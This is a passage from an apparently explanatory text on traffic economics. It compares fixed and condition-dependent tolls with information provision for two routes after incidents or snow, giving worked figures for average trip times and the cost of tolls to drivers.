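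Fixed tolls work poorly when incidents add a fixed delay. On normal days the toll should be one minute higher on route 1 than on route 2, but after an incident on route 1 it should be two minutes higher on route 2, the detour. If the toll stays at one minute on route 1 every day, it pushes drivers onto an already overcrowded detour after an incident, and the average trip takes 23.813 minutes, slightly longer than with no toll. The best fixed toll, 0.4 minutes on route 1, gives an average of 23.789 minutes. Informing everyone again leaves the average unchanged, because a fixed toll affects drivers just as a longer free-flow time would. Tolls that change with the state would reduce the average to 23.693 minutes.

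A toll that changes with road conditions also reveals them. Drivers who see a surcharge on the detour can tell there has been an incident on the main road. With the right tolls, this does no harm even if every driver knows.

The obvious objection to tolls is that drivers have to pay them. In the fixed-delay example, even the smallest tolls that achieve the saving cost the average driver 0.77 minutes' worth of money a trip and save 0.11 minutes, so drivers lose overall unless they get the revenue back. Griesbach and colleagues study information instead because toll collection is expensive to set up, and that expense is hard to justify for so small a saving. In the snow example, tolls would save more than three and a half minutes a trip, but all except 17 seconds of that would come from correcting everyday route choice, which tolls would do even without weather reports.
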